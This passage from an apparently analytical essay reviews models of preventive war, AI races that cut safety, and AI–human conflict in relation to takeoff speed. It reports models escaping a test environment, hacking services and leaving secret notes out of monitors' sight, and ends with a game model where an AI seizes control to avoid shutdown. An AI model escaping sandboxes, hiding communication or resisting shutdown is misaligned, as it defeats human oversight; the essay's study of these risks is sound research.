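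This is good evidence that slow takeoffs are safer than intermediate ones. Taken alone, it also suggests that risk rises steadily with speed, but it is a finding about what leaders expect, and it mainly separates slow change from fast. It provides little evidence about whether very fast takeoffs are safer than intermediate ones, which depends on whether an attack could still succeed. The study's framework is compatible with a peak at intermediate speeds, since leaders who expected a takeoff to be over in weeks might see no action that would work once it had started, though they might also decide to act before then.

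A passage Clark quotes helps explain why Burdette and Demelash still think war unlikely. Leaders might gamble on war if they believed that AGI would shift power decisively and irrevocably, that this would leave them at the mercy of enemies committed to destroying them, that force could prevent it, and that they could avoid a general war that would ruin them anyway. Few leaders are likely to believe all four. If a leader had a 50 percent chance of holding each belief, and the beliefs were independent, the chance of holding all four would be only about 6 percent. But beliefs like these tend to go together, and a single alarming event might make leaders adopt several.

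The low estimate is compatible with Delaney's 42 percent, because most of the attacks he has in mind would fall well short of war.

### Attacks by the leader

*Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* finds that states are more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. This is plausible because a state that already has AGI no longer has to rely on forecasts of what AGI can do. It can also use AGI to plan the attack and to defend itself against retaliation, so attacking may be easier and less risky for it than for a state that is behind.

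This affects the shape of the curve, because the leader needs no time to react to its own takeoff. Suppose the United States is nine months ahead and both countries would take off at the same speed. If a takeoff lasts three months, China will not have started its own when the United States finishes, and the United States will have superintelligence to itself for nine months. If a takeoff lasts five years, China will be 85 percent of the way through its own when the United States finishes, and probably too strong to attack without heavy losses. The leader's opportunity to attack therefore grows with takeoff speed, and does not obviously shrink at the fastest speeds.

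If wars to keep a monopoly are the more likely kind, total risk may rise with takeoff speed across more of the range than the worked model implies. But a state with an overwhelming lead might shut down its rival's programme without violence, so a very fast takeoff could end in domination rather than catastrophic conflict. The closest precedent is also evidence against wars of this kind, since the United States did not attack the Soviet Union to preserve its nuclear monopoly.

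Katzke and Futerman are mainly concerned with attacks to prevent a monopoly. They conclude that a race to superintelligence defeats its own purpose, because the belief that starts it also gives rivals a reason to attack. Their argument is strong against a government that thinks it can race openly and safely, but weaker as a prediction of war, because a government persuaded by it would slow down. War becomes likely if the leading state wrongly thinks its rival doesn't understand what is at stake, or if each is waiting for the other to back down.

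### Taiwan

A war over AI might begin over Taiwan rather than with an attack on a data centre. Rendall and colleagues see Taiwan as a flashpoint because of its chip plants and disputed status. Delaney adds that if fighting over Taiwan had already broken out, further attacks on AI infrastructure in the United States would seem less outlandish. A Taiwan crisis could thus remove much of the restraint that makes such attacks unlikely in peacetime.

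The chip plants matter more in a slow takeoff than in a fast one. Losing them would stop the supply of new chips but leave existing data centres running. Suppose the leader's stock of chips would otherwise double every year, but a war halts its growth from the first day of a takeoff. The leader would have 29 percent less computing power after six months than it would have had without the war, 75 percent less after two years, and 97 percent less after five years.

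A war over Taiwan would hurt China as well, but it might narrow the gap between the two countries, because the United States depends far more on the most advanced chips and Huawei's output is a small fraction of Nvidia's. China might therefore have a reason to accept such a war during a takeoff lasting several years. In a takeoff lasting a few months, cutting off the chips would come too late to matter much, unless Chinese leaders had foreseen the takeoff and acted years earlier.

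## What makes attack too costly or unnecessary

A state that sees a rival pulling ahead in AI and has time to attack may still hold back because it expects ruinous retaliation, doubts that an attack would achieve much, or concludes that it can live with the rival's lead. Some of these reasons are weaker in a fast takeoff, mainly because governments have less time to prepare.

### Nuclear deterrence

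Nuclear weapons reduce the danger of preventive war by making an attack on a nuclear power extremely risky. They also give a nuclear power less reason to fear falling behind, because a state that can destroy its rival's cities is very hard to conquer, however good the rival's AI is.

James Fearon makes the second argument in his chapter of Kreps and colleagues' collection. He thinks that even superintelligence is unlikely to free a country from the threat of nuclear attack. The country would have to eliminate nearly all of its rival's nuclear forces at once, or stop nearly every weapon the rival launched. Thousands of steps would have to go right the first time, without a realistic test. AI could not reliably estimate the odds of success, because it would have no data to base an estimate on. The rival would also respond to each new threat by hiding its weapons better, finding other ways to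 deliver them, or building decoys.

Fearon gives the example of North Korea, which has 2 percent of China's population, 7 percent of America's, and a tiny economy. Its nuclear weapons still make it fairly safe from invasion by either country. He compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win the auction if it cares more about the outcome, as a state fighting for its survival probably would.

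If Fearon is right, the shift in power at stake in an AI takeoff is smaller than many people fear. If nuclear weapons held the leader's final chance of winning in the worked model to 65 percent instead of 95, only an attack with an expected loss below about 7 percent, instead of 22, could be worthwhile with a six-month reaction lag. The limited strike considered earlier, with an expected loss of about 20 percent, would not be worthwhile at any speed. A cyberattack that destroyed only 5 percent of the benefits would still be worthwhile in takeoffs lasting from about ten months to three and a half years.

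A very fast takeoff could weaken this protection. In an interview that Rodriguez recorded for 80,000 Hours in November 2025, Sam Winter-Levy said that the danger depends on how quickly one state turns AI progress into a threat to another's nuclear forces and how quickly the other state adapts. Suppose the leader needs two years to develop such a threat and its rival needs three years to adapt. The rival would be vulnerable for one year. If a faster takeoff cut the leader's time to six months and the rival adapted no faster, the rival would be vulnerable for two and a half years.

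The rival might not know it had become vulnerable. Winter-Levy points out that other states could easily miss a sudden improvement in a government's use of AI to analyse intelligence it already collects. They would notice large new missile defences and so have more time to respond. Deterrence is therefore harder to maintain in a takeoff based mostly on software.

Even so, before the leader could use new capabilities, it would have to test them and change its military plans, and its political leaders would have to trust them. Nikita Lalwani, the other guest in the 80,000 Hours interview, doubts that a president would simply believe an AI system that claimed to know where all of China's nuclear weapons were. The threatened state could also respond with simple measures that don't require advanced AI. Wildeford and Delaney similarly think that a country behind in AI could probably still protect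 its ability to retaliate.

How much protection is enough to deter an attack depends partly on how much damage the attacker would accept. Many academics think a few surviving weapons would deter any sensible government. Others, including many American officials over the years, think losing two cities is very different from losing twenty, so even an imperfect ability to disarm a rival would matter. Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large lead in AI could undermine mutual assured destruction. Fearon's argument is stronger on whether a government could be confident of success than on whether a reckless government might gamble.

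Steps that states take to protect their nuclear forces carry their own risks. A government that feared losing contact with its forces might let lower-ranking commanders launch weapons, which would make an accidental war more likely. An AI discovery could create that fear suddenly, for example by exposing a flaw in the encryption that protects a government's orders to its forces. A fast takeoff could therefore produce a nuclear crisis even if no state could disarm another.

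### Why decisive victory stays hard

The political scientist Alex Weisiger argues in a paper for Perry World House that in wars fought without nuclear weapons, AGI would bring real military advantages but few easy victories. Armies make themselves unpredictable, so even a perfect strategist would often lose. When Germany conquered France in 1940, its plan depended on Allied generals failing to see in time where the main attack was coming. An AGI might have identified the same plan as the best one available, but the plan could still have failed.

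Even rapid weapons development may not give an army a lasting advantage. In Ukraine, each side has answered the other's drones with jamming, nets and other defences. Weisiger expects any weapon that gives one side a large advantage to become the other's main target, so an army using AGI would have to keep replacing its weapons. Winning battles might not bring political control either. The United States had ample military power in Afghanistan and Iraq but could not impose the government it wanted, and people who suspected that AGI was writing an occupier's propaganda might resist even harder.

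Some of these obstacles are greatest just after a very fast takeoff, when the leader has superhuman planning but only its old factories and weapons. They weaken as the leader builds new factories and weapons. Its rivals can use that time to adapt, but also to attack. Cyber operations are the main exception, because they need little new equipment. Weisiger thinks AGI could plausibly be far better than people at cyber operations, but he doubts that it could leave a whole country defenceless.

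He therefore considers preventive war over AGI unlikely if policymakers share his assessment. They would probably accept that assessment more readily in a slow takeoff, when they could see new weapons prove less decisive than advertised. In a fast takeoff, they might have to decide whether to attack before anyone had used the weapons in battle.

### Hardening and resilience

A state can also make an attack on its AI less useful by spreading its computing over more sites, protecting them better, and keeping spare capacity for recovery. Commercial pressure often favours very large data centre campuses instead. The Modern War Institute at West Point warns that these will become valuable strategic targets, and notes that Iran's attacks in 2026 struck three Amazon sites.

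Karl Mueller discusses the difficulties of hardening in his chapter of the Kreps and colleagues collection. Most of the costs come in advance, and companies may resist measures that make them less efficient. An attacker can also choose whichever weak point remains. Hardening does little to deter cheap attacks, because a state may try a cyberattack that costs almost nothing even if it will probably fail. If hardening stopped cyberattacks but left buildings exposed, it could make missile strikes more attractive.

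Threatening to retaliate avoids some of these costs, since the United States and China already have powerful armed forces. They can make the threat at any takeoff speed, but it works best against large attacks that nobody could disguise. A state that expects its sabotage to remain secret has less reason to fear retaliation. Mueller also warns against relying on retaliation in kind, because a state that was losing the AI race might willingly sacrifice its own AI programme to cripple a better one. He thinks it is useful under any strategy to be able to identify who carried out a secret attack.

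Hardening can also lead a state to attack sooner. Suppose a state values stopping a rival's takeoff at 10 and would lose 4 by attacking. The attack has a 60 percent chance of success now, but only 20 percent after the rival finishes hardening its data centres next year. By then, the state will know whether a takeoff is really coming.

Without the hardening, the state would do best to wait, since it could still attack next year if the danger proved real. With the hardening, an attack next year would be worth only 2 and cost 4, so the state must attack now or not at all. If it puts the chance of a takeoff at 50 percent, an attack now is worth 3 on average and costs 4, so it never attacks. If it puts the chance at 80 percent, an attack now is worth 4.8 on average, so it attacks. In this example, hardening prevents war if the state puts the chance of a takeoff below two thirds and hastens war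 if it puts the chance higher.

This is a good argument for hardening early, while rivals are still unsure that a takeoff is coming. A government that waited until a takeoff was obvious would alarm rivals who were already close to attacking. In a fast takeoff, it also might not finish in time, because building protected sites could take years.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States prepare in this way whatever course AI takes. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons as rivals produced them, rather than try to win the race to AGI or slow it down. These countermeasures would also make falling behind less dangerous for the United States, and so weaken its own motive for preventive war.

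An anonymous critique, *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), raises two objections. If AI improves itself very quickly, a country could survive the transition with its data centres intact and still fall hopelessly behind. China might also see American hardening as preparation for an attempt to dominate China. The first objection is serious for a takeoff lasting months, which would leave little time to develop countermeasures. The second depends on what else the United States is doing. Mueller notes that most ways of protecting AI facilities add little offensive power, but rivals would probably find them more threatening if the government were also racing towards superintelligence.

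Protection conflicts with MAIM, which works only if AI projects remain vulnerable to sabotage. In AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Khoja argue that threatening sabotage is self-defence against a rival's bid for total power. In their view, a leader that made its data centres invulnerable would remove an important check on its ambitions. Mueller accepts that a state cannot maximise both its protection and the reassurance that its vulnerability gives rivals. He adds that the American AI industry, which is large and partly redundant, would be hard to make vulnerable enough to reassure anyone.

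### Credible restraint

A leading state could instead try to solve the commitment problem directly, by convincing its rivals that it would not use its lead to destroy them. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine how the United States might do this. They define restraint as a decision not to threaten another country's survival, even if AI would make that easy.

They identify two main obstacles to a credible American promise of restraint. First, how the United States behaves today may reveal little about how it would behave once other countries could no longer punish it. Second, American intentions could change, because new leaders could take office or existing ones could become more ambitious as their power grew. A five-year takeoff would include at least one presidential election, so in this respect a slow takeoff makes restraint harder to promise.

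Patell and Guest adapt a signalling model in which the leader may be restrained or aggressive, and its rival doesn't know which. The leader sends a signal, and the rival then decides whether to attack. If it doesn't attack, the leader gains a decisive advantage and chooses whether to use it. Suppose each side would lose 4 in a preventive war, and an aggressive leader would gain 10 by using its advantage to subjugate its rival.

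A leader could not prove its good faith by spending money in advance. A restrained leader would pay up to 4 to avoid the war, while an aggressive leader would pay up to 14, because the payment would also secure its gain of 10. The aggressive leader would therefore match any payment the restrained one was willing to make, so the rival would learn nothing from it.

A penalty that applies only if the leader breaks its promise works better, but it must be at least as large as the gain from breaking it. If the gain is 10, a penalty of 9 would still leave the aggressive leader better off by 1. Damage to a country's reputation is one such penalty, but it would probably be too small, because a dominant country would need other countries' goodwill less, and American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary.

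These results assume that the leader will certainly gain a decisive advantage. In practice, rivals would have many doubts, which makes reassurance easier. Suppose a rival would lose 10 if it were subjugated and 4 in a preventive war that was sure to prevent subjugation. It should then attack only if it thinks the chance of subjugation is above 40 percent. If it sees an 80 percent chance each that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get it, and that the United States will use it to subjugate the rival, the overall chance is 51 percent, and it attacks. If modest signs of restraint reduce the last figure to 60 percent, the overall chance falls to 38 percent, and it does not attack.

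A rival that expects to catch up needs reassurance only until it does. If it thinks the American lead will last a year, a promise that seems reliable for two years may be enough.

Some of the measures Patell and Guest suggest would need little preparation, while the most ambitious depend on technology that doesn't exist yet. The durations in this table are rough judgements, except for the hardware controls, where Patell and Guest cite an estimate of "several years".

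| Measure | Time needed | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public pledges and regular diplomacy | Days to months | Promises cost little to make |
| Officials with a record of restraint | Months | They could change their minds or lose their jobs |
| Instructions for American AI models to respect other countries' sovereignty | Months | The government could remove the instructions or get round them |
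| More control for Congress over first strikes | Years | Several similar bills have failed |
| Hardware that blocks dangerous AI capabilities | Several years | Ordinary AI research could still lead to weapons |
| Chips kept abroad as security for a promise | Years | The leader might seize them or stop needing them |
| Weapons that work only in defence | Many years | The leader could trick them or build others |

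The measures that can be adopted quickly are mostly the weakest. Even a law might not keep up with AI. One American bill from 2014 would have covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. An AI-enabled attack might fall outside that definition, because it might involve no soldiers and be over in an hour.

Keeping chips abroad would create a larger penalty. The United States could place many of its AI chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. But a fast takeoff could shrink this penalty. If a tenth of American computing power was abroad and domestic computing power then grew tenfold, the share abroad would fall to about 1 percent. To maintain the penalty, the United States would have to keep sending more chips abroad while its rivals were losing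 the power to insist on it.

Another proposal is to disable important American systems automatically if the United States launched a first strike. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran is a partial precedent, because a complaint of serious violations would restore United Nations sanctions unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A false alarm might trigger the shutdown, and an adversary might try to trigger it on purpose. The United States could also build new AI systems that the mechanism couldn't disable.

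The most reassuring measure would be to make American AI unable to help subjugate another country. Developers cannot yet make models refuse such requests reliably, and rivals would need proof that no secret models existed. AI designed for harmless research might also invent something the armed forces could use. Each generation of AI would have to pass the restriction on to the next, which would be especially hard in a fast takeoff with many generations in quick succession.

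Signs of restraint can also backfire. New rules for secret AI weapons might lead rivals to believe that such weapons are close. Patell and Guest do not claim that restraint is the best strategy, and admit that the United States seems very unlikely to accept their more drastic proposals today. Their work is most persuasive when rivals are uncertain, and a sudden, obvious takeoff would remove much of that uncertainty.

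### Mazarr's combined programme

Michael Mazarr combines restraint and resilience in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, the reverse of MAIM. They could also work together on shared dangers, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. The United States would gather better intelligence on AI programmes in China and elsewhere, and keep investing so that it did not fall far behind.

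Resilience is the most important part of Mazarr's plan. It includes hiding, dispersing and defending AI facilities, protecting infrastructure, and preparing society to keep working during disruption. He argues that the Cold War stayed peaceful because each side could retaliate after an attack, whereas MAIM would make the threat to strike first permanent. He wants each side to be sure the other could still retaliate, even after an attack planned by superintelligence.

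He designed the programme for the gradual, uneven transition he expects. Neither country would have much to fear if the two stayed close in AI, but this is least likely in a fast takeoff. His promises of non-aggression would also be weakest then because, as he admits, the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to work. He thinks resilience would still help absorb the shock of a sudden crisis.

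Preparations that take years reduce the danger most in slow takeoffs. In the worked model with a six-month lag, an attack that destroys 10 percent of the benefits is worthwhile in takeoffs lasting from about eight months to ten and a half years. Suppose that hardening forces attackers to use more destructive methods, so that an attack destroys another 2 percentage points of the benefits for every year the takeoff lasts. The range then shrinks to between about nine months and just under five years. If governments prepared before the takeoff, so that an attack would destroy 25 percent of the benefits from the start, it would not be worthwhile at any speed.

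## Races between laboratories and between states that cut safety

A race for AI can also end in catastrophe without anyone attacking a rival's programme, because competitors may take risks with their own technology to stay ahead. AI laboratories can take such risks as easily as states.

Competing laboratories might steal each other's models, sabotage each other's computers, skimp on their own safety work, or persuade governments to take their side. Police and courts can usually deal with theft and sabotage between companies. These crimes could lead to catastrophic conflict mainly if the companies were in rival countries and a government treated an attack on its company as an attack on the state. Appealing to governments is also dangerous, because a laboratory that warns that a foreign rival is about to win spreads the fears that lead states to consider preventive attack.

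Cutting safety could lead to catastrophe more directly. A laboratory that rushed could lose control of a powerful AI, which might then seize power violently.

An accident caused by poor safety can also look like sabotage. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. OpenAI did not seem to know what the models were planning. If they had broken into a foreign military network instead, that country's government might have taken it for an American attack.

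### When a small lead decides the race

*Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models how states choose between safety and speed. An earlier draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), lets the competitors be firms or states.

Each of two competitors has capability x and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety takes effort away from the race, so a competitor's performance is k = x − s. The winner deploys the technology, which works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each competitor gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − η if its rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. The enmity η is how much each competitor minds losing to the other.

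The first competitor's chance of winning is:

e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂))

The number m is the decisiveness of the race. If m is 0, the winner is random, and if m is very large, the better performer almost always wins, however small its lead. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman assumed this extreme case in an influential 2016 model.

If two competitors are equally capable and know it, each chooses a safety level of 2/(mη), or full safety if that exceeds 1. The next table shows the resulting risk of disaster when enmity is high (η = 0.9). It also shows the risk when one side is ahead by 0.5, which is half the performance a competitor would give up for full safety.

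| Decisiveness (m) | Risk with equal rivals | Risk with one side ahead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0% | 5% |
| 5 | 56% | 41% |
| 10 | 78% | 53% |
| 20 | 89% | 54% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 44% |

When a small lead decides the race, each side gains more by cutting safety, and evenly matched rivals cut it most. A side that is ahead can be more cautious. If even a tiny lead decides the race, the leader also wins almost every time, so the laggard's recklessness matters less and the risk falls slightly.

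Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that competitors who learn about each other's capabilities compete less if they are far apart but cut safety sharply if they are close. In their main example, openness is safer than secrecy if m is below about 6 and more dangerous if m is higher.

Their historical illustrations show both effects. In the late 1950s the US Air Force wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States hurried to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 missiles and the Soviets had 4, so better information might have calmed that race. The launch of Sputnik in 1957, by contrast, intensified competition because it showed American leaders that a rival they had underestimated was slightly ahead. These cases fit the model but don't test it, since the researchers chose them as illustrations.

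Transparency can prevent attacks based only on suspicion, as in Debs and Monteiro's model, but it could also make both sides less careful with their own AI if they turn out to be nearly level in a decisive race.

The risk is higher still if the loser's technology can also cause a disaster, which seems likely for AI. If overall safety depends equally on both sides' choices, each side bears the full burden of its own caution but gets only part of the benefit. With equal rivals and m at 5, the risk of disaster then rises from 56 to 76 percent.

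### Laggards that can still win

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race that unfolds over time, whereas each side in the model above makes one choice. Each of two states has one of three levels of knowledge and, in every period, a fixed chance of moving up a level. A state can wait, deploy the most powerful version of the technology it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. At the top level, it can deploy without risk.

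A state loses nothing if it wins, loses e (the level of enmity) if its rival wins, and loses 1 in a disaster. Because e is below 1, even bitter rivals would rather lose the race than suffer a disaster.

Whether a close race is more dangerous than an uneven one depends on whether the laggard would deploy early. If enmity is moderate or the laggard's technology is poor, it does not deploy early, and the risk rises if it catches up. If enmity is high and the laggard has a real chance of winning with its current technology, it deploys early despite the risk. Catching up then makes it more careful, because it can get the same performance at less risk. So the most worrying laggard is one that could still win, and helping it catch up might make everyone safer.

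Safer technology can also lead to more disasters. In one of their examples, where enmity is fairly low, both states hold back from using the most powerful version of the technology when it has a 21 percent chance of causing a disaster each time a state deploys it. If research cuts that chance to 16 percent, both use it at every stage of the race, and the total risk goes up. Further improvements reduce the risk because the states cannot become any more reckless.

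The model probably overstates how much waiting helps, because it assumes that a state can eventually master the technology completely. Stafford and colleagues get broadly similar results when they drop that assumption.

### Deploying at an expected loss

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that a danger, however large, would not make everyone stop if a disaster would hit both sides equally whoever caused it.

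Suppose a safe AI is worth 4 to the side that deploys it first and nothing to the other side. The side that deploys it loses 1 in doing so. The AI has an 80 percent chance of being safe, and each side loses 20 if it causes a disaster. Deploying it is then worth 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 20 − 1 = −1.8. Letting the rival deploy it is worth −0.2 × 20 = −4, because the side that holds back faces the same danger with no chance of the prize. So each side tries to deploy first, even though it expects to lose by doing so.

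Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "suicide region". In general, if the AI is safe with probability π, the prize is V, deployment costs I and a disaster costs each side D, then deploying first beats following if:

πV − (1 − π)D − I > −(1 − π)D

The loss from disaster, D, appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves V > I/π. Deploying is worthwhile in itself only if V > (I + (1 − π)D)/π. The suicide region lies between these two thresholds, and in the example it covers prizes from 1.25 to 6.25. Doubling D raises the upper limit to 11.25 but doesn't change the lower limit.

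Concern about safety can make a race worse. If each side thinks its own AI is 80 percent likely to be safe and its rival's only 70 percent, each would try to deploy first even if winning brought no other benefit. Tan finds this reasoning in the public statements of the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

The argument is weakest in assuming that the rival will deploy at once if you don't. If both sides waited, neither would lose anything, and both could do more safety research. The RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) includes this possibility in a model where two countries each choose normal or accelerated development. The first to reach AGI gets a payoff of A and the second gets B. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger, which can include war between great powers. A country that holds back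 while its rival accelerates has a chance x, below one half, of reaching AGI first.

Accelerating alone raises a country's expected prize by (0.5 − x)(A − B). If this gain is more than c, both countries accelerate, although both would be better off if neither did. This is the prisoner's dilemma of the title. If the gain is less than c, it is stable for both to hold back, but it is also stable for both to accelerate.

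For example, let A be 10, B be 2 and x be 0.3. Mutual restraint is worth 6 to each country. If c is 1, accelerating alone is worth 6.6, so both accelerate and each ends up with 5. If c is 2, accelerating alone is worth 5.6, so neither wants to accelerate first. But if a country is sure its rival will accelerate, it gets 4 by accelerating too and 2.4 by holding back. It loses c either way, so the danger has no effect on its choice, as in Tan's model.

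The two papers therefore disagree mainly about whether a country can count on its rival's restraint. Tan thinks it cannot once a race is under way, while Abraham and colleagues think it might be able to if both countries see the same dangers and each can verify what the other is doing.

Tan proposes either penalizing whoever deploys an unsafe AI or having the winner share the benefits. In his example, the loser would have to receive about 44 percent of them for both sides to wait as long as they should. A promise to share would have the same commitment problem as any other promise of restraint.

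### Speed in the race models

None of these models includes the duration of a takeoff. Decisiveness comes closest in the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, because they think states that expect rapid progress will usually also expect small leads to matter. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists were still publishing their work on fission. Once the path to a bomb looked short and clear, the American government spent heavily on it and accepted more risk.

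If decisiveness rises with speed, risk mostly does too. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that risk fell only mildly when m went above 20 in their simulations with public information. This peak of sorts arises because laggards have little chance of winning, not because of a lack of time to react. Decisiveness also need not rise with speed, since fast progress could be so erratic that a small lead meant little.

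Stafford and colleagues model speed as each side's chance of moving up a level in each period. If neither side deploys early, a laggard one level behind has about a 25 percent chance of mastering the technology first when progress is very slow, but only 5 percent when each side has a 90 percent chance of advancing in every period. Faster progress therefore gives the laggard more reason to gamble on deploying early, but fewer periods in which to do it. This could produce a peak at intermediate speeds, but Stafford and colleagues did not look for one. The peaks they found concern how capable the laggard is and how dangerous the technology is.

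In Tan's model, the growth rate of AI's value has no effect on when the two sides deploy. Speed matters only because it leaves less time for safety research, so the danger rises steadily with speed. Suppose that research gives a 39 percent chance of a safe AI after one year and a 78 percent chance after three. If the loss from a disaster is set at 20, the suicide region is more than five times as wide after one year as after three.

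The RAND model can produce a real peak, but only if the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. Suppose they agree to restraint, and both accelerate from the next round on if either breaks the agreement. In each round before AGI, a country gets 1 if both show restraint, 4 if it accelerates alone, and 0 if both accelerate. The shared cost c is 1, and accelerating alone adds 0.5 to a country's expected prize if AGI arrives in that round.

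| Chance that AGI arrives in a round | Gain from breaking the agreement | Loss from breaking it | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 0.85 | 1.11 | Restraint holds |
| 50% | 2.25 | 2.00 | Restraint fails |
| 20% | 3.30 | 5.00 | Restraint holds |

Restraint fails only when the chance of AGI in each round is between about 37 and 77 percent. Above that range, AGI is so close that a competitor that cheats has little chance to enjoy the early profits, and below it, AGI is far enough off that the cheater suffers many rounds of punishment.

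This peak is sensitive to the numbers chosen. With the other numbers unchanged, it disappears if accelerating alone brings less than about 3.4 per round. If accelerating alone adds 2 to the expected prize instead of 0.5, restraint fails whenever AGI is likely to arrive soon, so the fastest races are dangerous too. Abraham and colleagues conclude simply that restraint is easier when AGI is less likely to arrive in any given round. The model also covers the time until AGI, not the takeoff that follows.

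Together, the models are much stronger evidence that close, decisive races are dangerous than that intermediate speeds are. They also weaken the case that a very fast takeoff is safe, because a laboratory can still skip a safety test even if a government has no time to prepare an attack.

### What laboratories did in 2025 and 2026

Some of the laboratories' behaviour fits the models. Abraham and colleagues report that in 2025 Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, pushed its AI team to work 60-hour weeks to win the race to AGI. Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI monitored the training runs it considered most dangerous, but not every run in which AI models used tools. Its agents had been leaving one another secret notes on a message board for months. The gap in monitoring may have been a result of competition, or OpenAI may have failed to see the danger.

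OpenAI's response fits this pattern less well. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, announced that OpenAI had stopped some training of its latest models for two weeks. Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, was still on hold. New monitoring would use about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it covered. OpenAI said the changes had caused great cost and delays. Forlini reports that this was the first time the company had paused development over safety.

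A second pause followed within weeks. On 20 September an AI agent in training found a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions and reached a public chatbot, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It later reported that the pause had ended on 1 October. That month it also said it would no longer give frontier models internet access during training (Campbell, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, 2026).

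In Tan's model, a limited disaster slows a race only if it changes what the competitors stand to gain or lose. OpenAI nevertheless slowed down without an agreement with its rivals. One likely reason is that an incident like the Hugging Face attack hurts the company responsible more than its competitors, so the harm does not cancel out between them. OpenAI had also found that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached a level of hacking ability at which OpenAI's policy required a pause.

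The pauses are still weak evidence that laboratories would hold back when it mattered most. Both came after safeguards had failed, and neither lasted long enough to determine who won a race. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters that the industry needed tools to coordinate this kind of pacing between laboratories and between countries.

Pausing for safety would put a laboratory at a greater disadvantage in a faster takeoff. A two-week pause takes up about 2 percent of a two-year takeoff, but about 15 percent of a three-month one. A laboratory with a lead of only a few weeks might accept the pause in the slower takeoff but refuse it in the faster one.

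## Conflict between AI systems and people

A laboratory that cuts back on safety work may build an AI whose aims differ from the laboratory's. An AI's aims here are the outcomes its planning favours, and it need not be conscious to have them. If such an AI were powerful enough, it and the people around it would be two parties with conflicting interests, much like rival states.

### Goldstein's argument

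The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2026), applies the bargaining theory of war to conflict between AI and people. He considers AI whose goals conflict with people's, that can anticipate what others will do, and that is about as capable as people. He thinks the theory covers a wide middle range of ability. Outside that range, a much weaker AI would pose little threat, and a much stronger one would have no need to bargain with people.

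The AI side could be a single system, many copies of one system, or a loose alliance, and would not have to be a state. Goldstein points out that most wars today are civil wars, and people and AI systems might fight one inside an existing country.

As with states, AI systems and people would both do better by agreeing on a peaceful division than by fighting. Goldstein argues that they might fail to agree, because they would lack several things that help states make peace.

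Bargaining is easier when both sides agree on who would win a war, but people and AI systems may not agree. Scores on AI tests don't translate into a chance of victory, nobody has ever fought such a war, and the two sides might read the same evidence differently. People might also be overconfident. Those who assume that AI will always be obedient will see no reason to bargain with it.

The AI side would also struggle to make believable promises, because its power would be growing. Goldstein expects AI to improve as developers add data and computing power, sometimes in sudden jumps, and perhaps also by improving itself, which would make people the declining side. Following Levy, he considers fast shifts more dangerous than slow ones. He thinks sudden jumps may be among the most dangerous, because bargaining can often keep up with continuous change. Some compromises would themselves shift power,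 since a right to improve itself would strengthen an AI and accepting an off switch would weaken it.

Finally, the two sides might find it hard to keep a war limited. States often do this by respecting obvious boundaries, such as a coastline or the line between conventional and nuclear weapons. In Goldstein's example, each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total one. If only one side holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Holding back is therefore the better choice only if a side thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to do the same. States can build that confidence because each has cities and civilians to lose. An AI might have neither, and its data centres might be inside human cities.

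Goldstein's discussion of speed suggests that risk rises steadily as takeoff gets faster, but the limits he sets on the bargaining theory suggest that this may not hold for very fast takeoffs. If the middle range of AI ability covers half the progress to superintelligence, AI would spend a year there in a two-year takeoff but only about six weeks in a three-month one. After that, people would be too weak for the theory to be very informative.

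### The confrontation game

*War or Peace Between Humanity and Artificial Intelligence* (Totschnig, 2023) argues that writers on AI risk had neglected one motive for conflict: an AI might come to see people as a threat to its existence. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) builds a game-theoretic model around that motive.

In his model, an AI earns a reward of 1 in every period that it keeps running. People shut it down with probability p in each period, and it then earns nothing more. The AI can instead seize control at a one-off cost C and run forever with no risk of shutdown. It discounts each later period by a factor γ. Its two options are worth:

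- cooperating: 1/(1 − γ(1 − p))
- seizing control: γ/(1 − γ) − C

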